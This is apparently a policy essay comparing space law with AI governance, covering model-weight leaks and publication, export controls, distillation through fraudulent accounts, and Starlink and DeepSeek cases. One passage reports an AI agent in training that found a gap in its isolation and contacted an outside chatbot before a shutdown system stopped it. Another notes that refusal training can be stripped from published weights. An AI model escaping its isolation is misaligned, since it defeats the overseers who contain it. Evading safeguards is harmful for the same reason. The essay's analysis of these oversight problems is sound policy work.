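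Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. The 2023 order set a limit on the size of a computing cluster within one data centre, so a company could have stayed under it by using three smaller clusters in separate data centres. A threshold on total operations would still legally apply, but inspectors would have to add up work done in different places and perhaps in different countries. Google has trained frontier models across more than one data centre since at least 2023, using large, easily visible sites linked by fast private connections.

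Training on scattered machines over the internet would be harder to detect, but for now such runs are much smaller than frontier runs. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained the model INTELLECT-1 on computers in five countries. Training its 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 operations, so a run of 10^26 would be about 1,700 times larger. Distributed training is therefore a weak objection to licensing frontier runs in 2026, although it becomes stronger as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Computers in orbit would raise a separate problem of jurisdiction.

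AI training differs most from a launch in what happens after the licensed step. Meta used up to 16,000 H100 chips to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, but a single server with eight of them can run it if the weights are stored at one byte per parameter. Such a server fits in a cupboard, and ordinary businesses buy thousands of them. A government that licensed the training run would be overseeing an installation that satellites can photograph, but anyone who later obtained the weights would need only one server to run the model.

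## Leaked and published model weights

A satellite is one object with one operator. Building a second takes parts, months of work and another rocket, and only people with the codes for its radio link can command it. Model weights are a file that anyone with access can copy exactly, while the owner keeps the original and may never notice. A country that passes on a set of weights also still has them, whereas France no longer had Spot-7 once Azerbaijan took it over.

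Model weights are large files, but they can be copied in hours. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 671 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and takes about 90 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Newer models are bigger. The investor Tunguz puts Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, at 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, copying them over the same connection would take a little over six hours.

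### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. Researchers who wanted the weights had to apply, agree to use them only for non-commercial research and wait for Meta's approval. On 3 March somebody posted a link to all four models, about 220 gigabytes in total, on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

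Meta sent removal requests to sites where developers share code and models. The sites took down some links, but people still had the copies they had downloaded. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. Three days later, a Stanford group presented Alpaca, which it had made by training the same small model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for under $600 in total. Stanford soon took its public demo of Alpaca offline, partly because the model made things up, but anyone who had the LLaMA file could still use the training method.

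Two US senators wrote to Meta that June to ask how it had assessed the risk of a leak. By then no order to the company could have recovered the weights, and the files would not decay on their own. The FCC was in a better position with Swarm, because the company could still turn off its satellites' transmitters and the satellites would eventually burn up.

The leak caused no known disaster, and in July 2023 Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. Its licence forbade military uses. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, described a military intelligence tool they had built on a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Meta said this broke its terms, but it could not take the model back from the researchers.

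### The spread of DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek deliberately published R1's weights on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek also explicitly allowed others to train models on R1's answers.

Clément Delangue, the head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, said that within about a week developers had put more than 500 derivatives of R1 on the site. He said people had downloaded these 2.5 million times, about five times as often as the original. A few weeks later he counted thousands of variants and more than 10 million downloads. One group had meanwhile compressed the model to 131 gigabytes, with some loss of quality, so that it needed much less hardware.

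Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one developer may download the same file many times. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that people did economically valuable work with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight models of summer 2026, but that nobody did with R1. The claim about R1 is surely too strong, but it suggests that R1's copies far outnumbered its serious users.

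Copies of R1 would be hard to register because a person can make one without involving anyone else, which is not true of launching a satellite. A state that wanted a complete list of copies would have to rely on strangers in other countries to report themselves. The number of copies would not by itself make a register unworkable, since the UN's register already includes thousands of Starlink satellites.

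It is also unclear which state would be liable for a copy. Microsoft and Amazon offered DeepSeek's R1 from their own data centres before the end of January 2025. In February the American start-up Perplexity published R1 1776, a version it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. Suppose a customer uses R1 1776 on an American company's servers to attack a hospital in Brazil. If AI law copied the rule that a launching State stays liable permanently, China would have to pay for damage done through an American service that neither Beijing nor DeepSeek could turn off. The United States might share the liability, but Brazil could still demand the whole sum from China.

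If responsibility followed whoever runs the model, the United States would answer for the attack, which makes more sense because it can give orders to the company with the servers. This rule works when large, known companies run the model, but it works badly when a person runs it on a private server, because the home state may not be able to find them. The set of launching States is complete on the day of a launch, whereas any number of new operators can appear in any country after a model is published.

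Publication is a better candidate for state responsibility. It has a date, a known publisher and usually a known home state, and it is that state's last chance to prevent the copying. Publishing weights is in these respects like launching a satellite without engines, as Swarm did. A government could require permission to publish even though it could never supervise what followed. The United States doesn't ask for a check before publication. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews have so far not covered open-weight models.

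### An export licence for weights

A week before R1 appeared, the United States tried to license the movement of model weights, but only weights that companies kept secret. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a Commerce Department rule of 13 January 2025, mostly concerned exports of AI chips. According to its abstract in the Federal Register, it also added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", where "dual-use" means having both civilian and military uses. The new export classification was 4E091.

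In the American list of controlled exports, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, which covers blueprints and production methods. The rule thus treated weights like the plans for a machine. The United States controls satellite plans in a similar way. But a thief needs only suitable computers to run a model from its stolen weights, whereas using stolen satellite plans still requires building the satellite and finding a rocket.

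The control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A company needed a licence to send such weights to any foreign country, and officials would start from a presumption of refusal. An exception let companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries move weights to most destinations without applying. The rule could also cover weights that other foreign companies had trained abroad on American-controlled chips.

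Published weights were exempt, as published information generally is under US export law. A company would therefore have needed a licence to send its unpublished weights to one firm in Brazil, but not to post them online for anyone to download. An export licence restricts nothing once a file is available to everyone, though the difference in treatment looks perverse. The rule also covered only the weights themselves, so the Brazilian firm could have kept sending questions to the model over the internet while the file stayed in the United States.

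Few models would have met the definition in the rule's first year. Epoch AI's rough estimate of the compute used to train GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, is 6.6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. Its rough estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released a month earlier, is 5 × 10^26, which is above it. Epoch AI's estimate for the May 2025 version of R1 is 4 × 10^24, so the rule would not have covered R1 even if DeepSeek had been an American company and had kept the weights secret.

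Companies never had to comply with the AI diffusion rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that they had 120 days to prepare, which made the deadline 15 May 2025. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the department told its officers not to enforce the rule in the meantime and promised a replacement.

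The department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The last complaint was about chips, since the rule sorted countries into tiers and capped how many chips most of them could buy. The control on weights was dropped with the rest of the rule. So the episode provides almost no evidence about whether a licence for weights would work, but it shows that the government thought it could require one without new legislation.

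### Learning from another model's answers

Even a perfect lock on the weights would not prevent distillation, in which a laboratory trains its own model on a stronger one's answers. At each step of training it adjusts its model to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the token at position t in the stronger model's answer, and p is the probability the new model assigns to that token, given the question and the earlier tokens. The sum runs over the whole answer. The loss falls as the new model becomes more likely to write what the stronger one wrote. The laboratory never sees the stronger model's weights, and it ends up with different ones.

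Space has no equivalent of distillation, since a customer who receives a satellite's pictures can't use them to build a second satellite. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute in 2026 was about Chinese laboratories distilling American models without permission.

On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly went through resellers that spread their questions over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

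The alleged methods fit the aim of training a model. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gives a new model the intermediate steps to imitate as well as the result. Others had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so DeepSeek could use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

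The claims grew over the year. In June, Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of the largest such campaign yet. On 8 September, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), Anthropic's own September report attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and 12.1 million in two weeks of July, or about ten every second, to DeepSeek. OpenAI similarly accused Moonshot at the end of September (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

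DeepSeek distilled R1 with about 800,000 examples. The 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's first accusation against DeepSeek are less than a fifth of that, and would hardly explain how the company built its models. The 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba are almost 190 times the 800,000 DeepSeek used, though not every exchange makes a useful example.

China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound" and threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to hold back Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, replied that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder" behind it (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation'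 claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

Tian is right about the technique, but this doesn't address the charge of using false accounts. The ministry's legal argument is stronger. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) notes that distillation is not illegal, and Anthropic's February complaint was based on its terms of service and regional restrictions. A rule making China responsible for its companies would give the United States no claim over distillation unless states also agreed that distilling without permission was wrong.

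Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusations, and outsiders cannot inspect the account data behind them. But a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents supports them, finding increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on American output. At least one large Chinese company, ByteDance, also seems to have thought the practice both useful and improper. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that the company's founder forbade researchers to distil rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result.

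Nobody has shown how much of China's progress comes from distillation. EconoTimes points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure this. Anthropic argues that the accusations strengthen the case for chip controls, because distilling at scale takes advanced chips. Reuters, by contrast, concludes that distillation could undercut those controls by letting Chinese developers build on American models. Both effects are possible because distillation needs some chips, but far fewer than discovering the same abilities independently.

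A developer can defend better against distillation than against the copying of published weights, because every question has to pass through its servers. Anthropic claimed to have traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. In October it reported that new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%, while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.1% of requests. Those are early results from the company itself. Martindale also describes a route that such safeguards may miss, in which laboratories buy records of other people's conversations with the model.

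### Closed weights and the lag behind them

Many of these problems do not arise while a developer keeps the weights on servers it controls. Like a working satellite, a closed model has one operator, which the home state can order to shut it down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out how the company contains and monitors its models from training to release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop the output of any model running on the company's research computers within 35 seconds of a decision.

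OpenAI designed Control Room so that the models stop if the system fails. In this respect it is better than control over a satellite, which stays in orbit after losing contact with the ground and can still hit something.

The 35 seconds don't include the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards, describes a case from 20 September in which an AI agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI was still able to stop it, whereas nobody could have stopped every copy of R1.

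The strongest models are also closed ones, and open-weight models reach the same level some months later. Epoch AI estimates this lag with an index that combines many tests. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on it, a little below the 153.5 of Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro from five months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such estimates. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made its own for hacking skills, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

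| Period or date of estimate | Abilities compared | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| October 2025 | General | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The figures come from different tests, so they don't establish a trend. But the lag is well under a year in all of them, and it tends to be longer for hacking than for general ability.

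On the hardest tasks, the gap can be wider than an estimate in months suggests. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together in July. CAISI (2026) reports that the two institutes asked models to write attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models gained full control of the program in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this. A model trained on another model's answers would learn least where that model refuses to help, and American developers block many requests about hacking.

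Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no defenders, so the result is weak evidence about well-protected companies, but small and neglected ones may be in danger. AISI adds that once a model's weights are published, its developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that people who have the weights can often remove its training to refuse harmful requests.

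### What a licence could do in the months between

Until open-weight models catch up, a home state has real authority over the most dangerous abilities. If testers found that a new closed model could break into well-defended systems, a licence could forbid the developer to publish the model's weights, limit access to vetted customers and require the developer to help software companies fix the flaws first. The state could count on roughly four to seven months after release before an open-weight model could do the same, plus the time the developer had spent testing the closed model internally.

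That is enough time to repair some software, if defenders work quickly. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. For flaws like these, the useful lead is the time between writing a fix and installing it on people's computers.

The lead would also depend on other governments. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and an American licence cannot stop a company in China from publishing its next one. A licence could even shorten the lead by delaying American releases while Chinese developers carried on at the same pace. But if Chinese laboratories rely heavily on distillation, which means training on the answers of American models, the delay would slow them too, because they can't query a model before its release.

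A thief who copied R1's 671 gigabytes at one gigabit per second would catch up in 90 minutes, whatever the average lag. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it limited how quickly data could leave the systems that held its weights. At ten megabits per second, R1 would take more than six days to copy, and at one megabit per second about two months. That gives security staff time to notice the theft, provided that the thief can't compress the file much or carry it out on a drive.

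Insiders and business partners are harder to guard against. In January 2024 somebody posted online a model that the French developer Mistral had shared privately, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. That year, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and computing systems, most of them over about twelve months. A 2024 study of weight security by the think tank RAND listed 38 kinds of attack and concluded that defending against the most capable states would take years more work. Developers have since given their own models access to source code and internal systems, which creates another possible route for leaks. OpenAI monitors the models its staff use, especially for attempts to send data outside the company.

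A licence could require the developer to meet a security standard and let inspectors test its compliance, and state liability would give the home state a reason to impose those conditions. The Liability Convention excuses a launching State from absolute liability only to the extent that the claimant state, or people it represents, caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence, so hijacking by a third party is no excuse. Under the same rule for AI, if criminals stole an American model and used it to shut down a Canadian power station, the United States would owe Canada compensation however carefully the developer had guarded the weights.

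## Starlink in Iran and DeepSeek in Italy

A country that objects to a foreign satellite service or AI model usually has no authority over the company behind it. The country can act on its own territory or ask the company's home state to act. Iran has tried both since 2023 against Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Italy acted alone against DeepSeek in January 2025, because no treaty obliged China to help.

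### The consent rule

Satellites may pass over a country without its permission. But a Starlink customer needs a terminal, a dish that can fit in a backpack. Because the terminal sends signals to the satellites as well as receiving them, radio law treats it as a transmitting station, which needs the consent of the country where it is located. Iran has never given that consent.

ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services*, a web page that collects the decisions in the Iranian case, sets out the rule. Article 18 of the Radio Regulations, the treaty on the use of radio frequencies, bars private people and companies from operating a transmitter without a government licence. Resolution 22, which ITU members adopted in 2019 and revised in 2023, applies this to satellite terminals:

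1. Terminals may transmit from a country only if that country has authorized them.
2. The notifying administration, the state that filed the frequencies, must limit the terminals in each country to the authorized ones "to the extent practicable".
3. If unauthorized terminals appear anyway, the country where they are must do what it can to stop them, and the notifying administration must cooperate with it "to the maximum extent possible".

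The rule normally causes little trouble. In the March 2026 minutes, Vallet, who heads the ITU's space services department, describes the usual case. A company sells its service legally in a country, and some unlicensed terminals get onto the network. The company is losing money and its reputation may suffer, so it wants them off as much as the two governments do. One government writes to the other, and ITU staff seldom have to intervene. Vallet knew of no other country that had needed help finding terminals for a service it had not allowed at all.

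Starlink had no legal business in Iran to protect. Smugglers brought its terminals into the country after the United States widened a sanctions licence in September 2022 to let American companies offer Iranians more internet services.

### Why Iran complained to Norway

SpaceX is an American company, and the United States licenses its launches and satellites. But Norway had filed for the frequencies that Starlink used. A company may ask any willing government to file for it. Since earlier filings have priority over later ones, the company has a reason to choose whichever government will file soonest.

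The Norwegian filing listed the United States as an "associated administration". From October 2023 until late 2024, the Radio Regulations Board, twelve specialists whom ITU members elect to apply the regulations, addressed its requests to both governments. In 2025 it addressed them to Norway and sent the United States only copies. By November 2025, Iran had complained that it was difficult to correspond with two governments about one service. That month the Board concluded that an associated administration has no obligations, and that filings name one only to help other states find the interested parties.

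The United States later became answerable in its own right because it became a second notifying administration for Starlink. By March 2026, it had brought into use frequencies from its own filing that supported the system.

For three years, the state that answered for Starlink's radio signals was not the state that licensed the company. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, a complaint would have gone to the United States. But Iran signed the treaty without ratifying it, and unwanted internet access is not "damage" under the Liability Convention, so the ITU was the better forum. An AI agreement that let developers choose which state registered their models could lead to the same split, and developers could choose a state with little power over them.

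### The arguments

Iran first brought its complaint to the Board in March 2023, and the Board asked for evidence. Iran then tested a terminal on its territory and showed that the terminal could reach an internet exchange abroad. Iran said that people had imported the terminals illegally and used subscriptions registered to addresses in other countries. Iranian officials could not find all the terminals, because they are small and portable and the country is large and mountainous. The officials wanted the operator to switch the terminals off.

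Norway and the United States replied that Starlink did not market, sell or activate terminals in Iran, and that its contracts forbade customers to use them where the service was unauthorized. When Iran identified specific terminals, the company permanently disabled them. But both governments said it was not practicable to check the location of every terminal in the world.

In early 2024, the Board found a weakness in this defence. People who connected from Iran saw a warning in English and Persian, so Starlink's system evidently checked where they were. The Board also noted that the company had cut off terminals by location in several other countries. It repeatedly asked why Starlink could not do the same in Iran, and neither government gave a specific explanation.

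Over the next year, the dispute moved from what Starlink could do to what the rules required. The Board accepted that an operator doesn't have to exclude a country from its coverage area or keep track of every terminal that other countries have licensed. But it held that once a country reports unauthorized transmissions, an operator that can locate and disable the terminals must do so, even if the country can't say where they are.

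Norway answered that the regulations did not explicitly require this, and that it would not impose such a requirement on its operator unless they did. The United States argued that the Board was rewriting the decisions of treaty conferences, whose members had deliberately drafted Resolution 22 narrowly. It pointed out that the agenda of the next World Radiocommunication Conference, in 2027, includes an item on unauthorized terminals, and reasoned that if states still had to negotiate such a duty, they had not yet accepted it.

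This last argument has some force, but it isn't decisive. Beaumier, a Board member, replied that governments had proposed amendments to spell out what notifying administrations must do, not because they thought the Board had got the law wrong. Negotiators often clarify duties that already exist. The text of Resolution 22 also favours the Board, since a duty to cooperate "to the maximum extent possible" would mean very little if an operator that could solve the problem were free not to.

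The American submission also described protests in Iran and the government's shutdown of the internet. This argument is legally weaker but morally stronger. A smuggled terminal could be an Iranian's only link to the outside world during the shutdown, and the consent rule gives the Iranian government a right to have it disabled. Iran told the Board in January 2026 that the terminals had contributed to "terrorist operations". A consent rule for AI services would raise the same problem, because some governments would use it to demand that foreign developers cut off dissidents.

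### The findings of March 2026

In March 2026 the Board stated that Starlink could locate and remotely disable terminals. It found that Norway's conduct did not comply with Article 18, Resolution 22 or Resolution 25, an older decision on personal communications by satellite. It strongly urged Norway and the United States to have the operator disable the terminals in Iran immediately.

Iran had also asked the Board to begin suspending Starlink's frequencies. The Board concluded that the notifying administration's failure to comply with Resolution 22 did not give the Board authority to suspend a satellite system's frequencies. One member, Fianko, observed that the Board had already used all the tools it had and had no mandate to enforce its decisions.

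Norway had not answered Iran's latest submissions before that meeting. Neither Norway nor the United States answered before the next one, which ended on 3 July. ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026) reports that Iran again asked for a suspension, and that the Board repeated its requests and its conclusion that it could not order a suspension.

The Board can take frequencies away for other reasons. Before the same July meeting, ITU staff had asked China to show that its satellite network BLMIT-1 was still operating, sent two reminders and received no answer. The Board told the staff to delete the network's frequencies from the master register, which ended China's claim to them. Norway kept Starlink's frequencies even though the Board had found Norway in breach of a treaty rule.

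ITU members agreed to remove unused filings from the register because they block everyone else who needs the spectrum. They never attached a similar penalty to the consent rule, and they may not agree to one now, since cancelling Starlink's frequencies over its service in Iran would threaten a service that millions of people in other countries use legally.

Norway may have more leverage than the Board, since a notifying administration can give up its own filings. The United Kingdom did this in late 2025 with frequencies for a satellite that had failed. But a Norwegian threat to drop Starlink's filings would be hard to believe, for the same reason that a threat of suspension by the Board would be. A government that wanted to help Iran would do better to give the company a narrower order, backed by a fine.

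The Board will report the problem to the 2027 conference, to be held in Shanghai from 18 October to 12 November, according to Slovenia's communications regulator (AKOS, 2026). By then, more than four and a half years will have passed since Iran's first complaint. In January 2025, the space journalist de Selding, in *On Starlink in Iran & Russia jamming of European satellites*, saw this dispute and another over jamming as signs that the ITU would struggle to take on a new role in regulating space debris.

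Iran has meanwhile returned to ordinary diplomacy. On 4 October 2026 its foreign ministry summoned the Norwegian ambassador and demanded "effective and immediate" action, according to Xinhua's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over Oslo's inaction on Starlink's "unauthorized" operations* (2026). Iran chose Norway partly because Iran has had no diplomatic relations with the United States since 1980 and so had no American ambassador to summon.

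### Where Starlink did switch terminals off

Starlink has shut off unauthorized terminals elsewhere. In November 2025 the Board noted that the company had recently found and disabled more than 2,500 of them "in a given area". The Board did not name the area, but the figure matches SpaceX's announcement that October about terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. Many victims of these online scams are American, and a committee of the US Congress had already begun to look into Starlink's role.

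The company went further in Uganda, where Starlink was unlicensed but people used terminals they had bought abroad. On 2 January 2026, less than two weeks before a general election, Starlink told the national regulator that it had disabled every terminal in the country the day before. The authorities cut off public internet access shortly before the vote, so Starlink's decision removed one of the few ways around the blackout. Disabling terminals countrywide was the kind of restriction the Board had been asking for in Iran.

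Neither the American nor the Norwegian government is known to have ordered the Ugandan shutdown. SpaceX had its own motive for it, since its representatives had met President Museveni in 2025 to discuss entering the market. The company had no such prospect in Iran. The United States could have ordered SpaceX to comply with Iran's request, but it was an enemy of the Iranian government and by the spring of 2026 was at war with it.

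The consent rule therefore works when the company wants good relations with the receiving state, or when a state with authority over the company is willing to insist. Neither condition held in Iran's case. A single wartime case cannot show that the rule is useless, and the Board mainly hears disputes that governments have failed to settle themselves. But the case does show that space law depends on the home state's willingness to act, even when there is only one operator, the states responsible for it are known, and the operator can disable the equipment remotely. A similar AI rule would be least reliable between rivals such as the United States and China, where other countries most want it to work.

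Ukraine has the opposite problem, because it welcomes the service and relies on it in the war with Russia. According to ABC Nyheter's *Nye Starlink-problemer i Ukraina* (2026), President Zelenskyy complained in November 2026 of new limits on Starshield, SpaceX's version for governments, and blamed them for letting Russian attack drones through the country's defences. The consent rule entitles Ukraine to refuse a satellite service but not to keep one. Competitors have noticed this concern. According to a Space Intel Report headline the next day, the satellite company AST SpaceMobile promised government customers that they would keep the "kill switch". Countries that build public services on a foreign developer's closed model have a similar reason to ask who can turn it off.

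### Italy's order against DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot became one of the most downloaded phone apps in the world in the last week of January 2025, days after the company had published R1's weights. On 28 January the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to the two Chinese companies behind the service, one in Hangzhou and one in Beijing. It gave them 20 days to answer these questions:

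- Which personal data did they collect, from what sources and for what purposes?
- What was their legal basis for using the data, and did they store it on servers in China?
- What kind of information had they used to train the model?
- If they had collected personal data by scraping websites, how had they informed the people concerned, including those who had never signed up for the service?

The companies quickly replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 29 January the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

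The Garante called the reply "completely insufficient". On 30 January it ordered the two foreign companies, with immediate effect, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and opened an investigation. Legally, the order did not prohibit the model or by itself require Italian internet providers to block the website, although news reports described it as a ban on DeepSeek.

The website stayed reachable from Italy after the order, and people who had already installed the app could still open it. Other companies also offered R1 through their servers, and anyone could still download the weights. The order thus made DeepSeek's own service harder to get but removed neither the service nor the model from the country.

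DeepSeek's claim about the law was weak. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a company with no office in the Union if it offers goods or services to people there, even free of charge. Having a website that Europeans can open is not enough. But DeepSeek's app was in the Italian app stores until the company withdrew it the day before the order, which suggests that it had been offering the app to Italians.

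The company's later conduct is also hard to reconcile with the claim that it had nothing to do with Italy. In June 2025 the Italian competition authority opened a separate case because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that the chatbot can produce false information. The authority closed the case around the turn of the year, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to warn users more clearly. So DeepSeek did negotiate with an Italian regulator when it could easily fix the fault in dispute.

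Other countries got different results with similar tools. In February 2025 DeepSeek appointed a local representative in South Korea and suspended new downloads there while the privacy regulator examined the app. The app returned to Korean stores in late April, after DeepSeek made changes. In Germany, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek in May to stop its unlawful transfers of users' data to China or withdraw the app from German stores. The company did neither, so in June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, which required them to review it but let them decide whether to remove it.

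The Garante had more success against ChatGPT in 2023. It issued a similar order at the end of March, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy within a day. The company restored the service four weeks later, after giving people more information about their data and a way to object to its use in training. OpenAI wanted to stay in Europe, so it carried out the order for the regulator.

### How European law reaches foreign developers

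The EU cannot license a laboratory in Hangzhou or send inspectors there, so it sets conditions on access to its own market of about 450 million people. A developer that wants European customers has to accept them, wherever it trained the model.

Both the GDPR and the AI Act usually require a foreign company to name a representative in the EU. Under the GDPR, the representative is mainly a point of contact for regulators and the public. A company with no EU office does not get a single lead regulator, so Italy could act against DeepSeek without waiting for another member state.

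The AI Act goes further for general-purpose models. Since August 2025 a foreign developer must appoint an authorised representative in writing before it puts such a model on the EU market. The representative must:

- check that the developer has drawn up the required technical documents;
- keep copies of them for ten years;
- supply information to the Commission's AI Office on request;
- resign, and tell the AI Office why, if it believes that the developer is breaking its obligations.

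This last duty gives the representative a little leverage, since a developer whose representative has resigned can't lawfully put another model on the market until it appoints a replacement. But the representative is usually a small firm or a subsidiary, with no power to stop a training run or turn off a server in another country.

The requirement has a gap for open-weight models. The Commission's guidelines treat uploading weights to a public site as one way to put a model on the EU market. But the Act exempts developers of open-source models from appointing a representative unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. R1 fell below that threshold and had an open-source licence, so DeepSeek would not need a representative for it unless the Commission decided that it posed a systemic risk anyway. The exemption spares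 small open-source projects a burden, but it also means that European officials may have nobody in the EU to question about a model that has already spread.

Some developers respond to European rules by excluding European users. Meta's licence for Llama 4, published in April 2025, barred people and companies based in the EU from using the models, though it let them use products that contained the models. The weights remained on public websites, so people in the EU could still run the models in breach of the licence.

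A company that doesn't need European customers can also ignore European fines. Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet, argued, as DeepSeek did, that European law did not apply to it. Italy, France and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022. When the Dutch authority fined it another €30.5 million in 2024, it said the earlier fines did not seem to have changed the company's conduct and considered whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable.

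Home-state licensing can apply earlier than market-access rules and protect more people. A home state can require permission for a training run, or for using a model inside the company, before anyone else has access to it. The EU's powers mostly begin when a developer prepares to offer a model in the EU. A home state's order to shut a model down protects people everywhere, but a developer that leaves Europe can keep operating in every other country.

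Controlling market access also doesn't protect a country from users elsewhere. Suppose a developer stays out of the EU, and a criminal in a third country uses its model to attack an Italian hospital. The Commission would have no European sales to restrict. Under a rule modelled on Article VI, Italy could bring a claim against the developer's home state even if the developer had never sold anything in Italy.

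Smaller countries have the most to gain from such a rule. DeepSeek and OpenAI have good commercial reasons to listen to the EU but fewer to listen to Uganda or Bolivia, and a country with a small market can't change that by passing a law. State responsibility is attractive because a claim doesn't depend on the size of the claimant's market. Iran's experience suggests that this advantage is limited, since a claim is less useful against a state that is willing to be found in breach.

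### What each country could stop

The two cases involve three different things to control: satellite terminals, a chatbot that one company runs, and copies of a file.

| | Starlink terminals in Iran | DeepSeek's app and website in Italy | Downloaded copies of R1 in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the receiving state can do alone | Seize terminals and jam reception | Press app stores to remove the app; have internet providers block the site | Act against users it can identify |
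| Who can switch it off across the country | SpaceX | DeepSeek | Nobody |
| Which state could order that | The United States, and Norway through its filings | China | None |

Iran had the most physical means of enforcement. Police can find a terminal in a house, it needs a clear view of the sky, and anyone nearby with the right equipment can detect its transmissions. *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over US weaponization of Starlink for subversion* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, links to a report from that March of a large seizure by the intelligence ministry. Vallet also mentioned news reports that Iran was jamming Starlink reception on its own territory, which he thought international law did not strictly prohibit. Terminals were still operating that summer.

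Italy had an easier first step, because two American companies control the official app stores on nearly all phones. Website blocks are easier to get around, since a person in Milan can use a virtual private network (VPN) to route traffic through Switzerland and appear to be in Zurich. Sending police to look for phones with the DeepSeek app would have been out of proportion to the Garante's complaint, and a democracy would hardly consider it.

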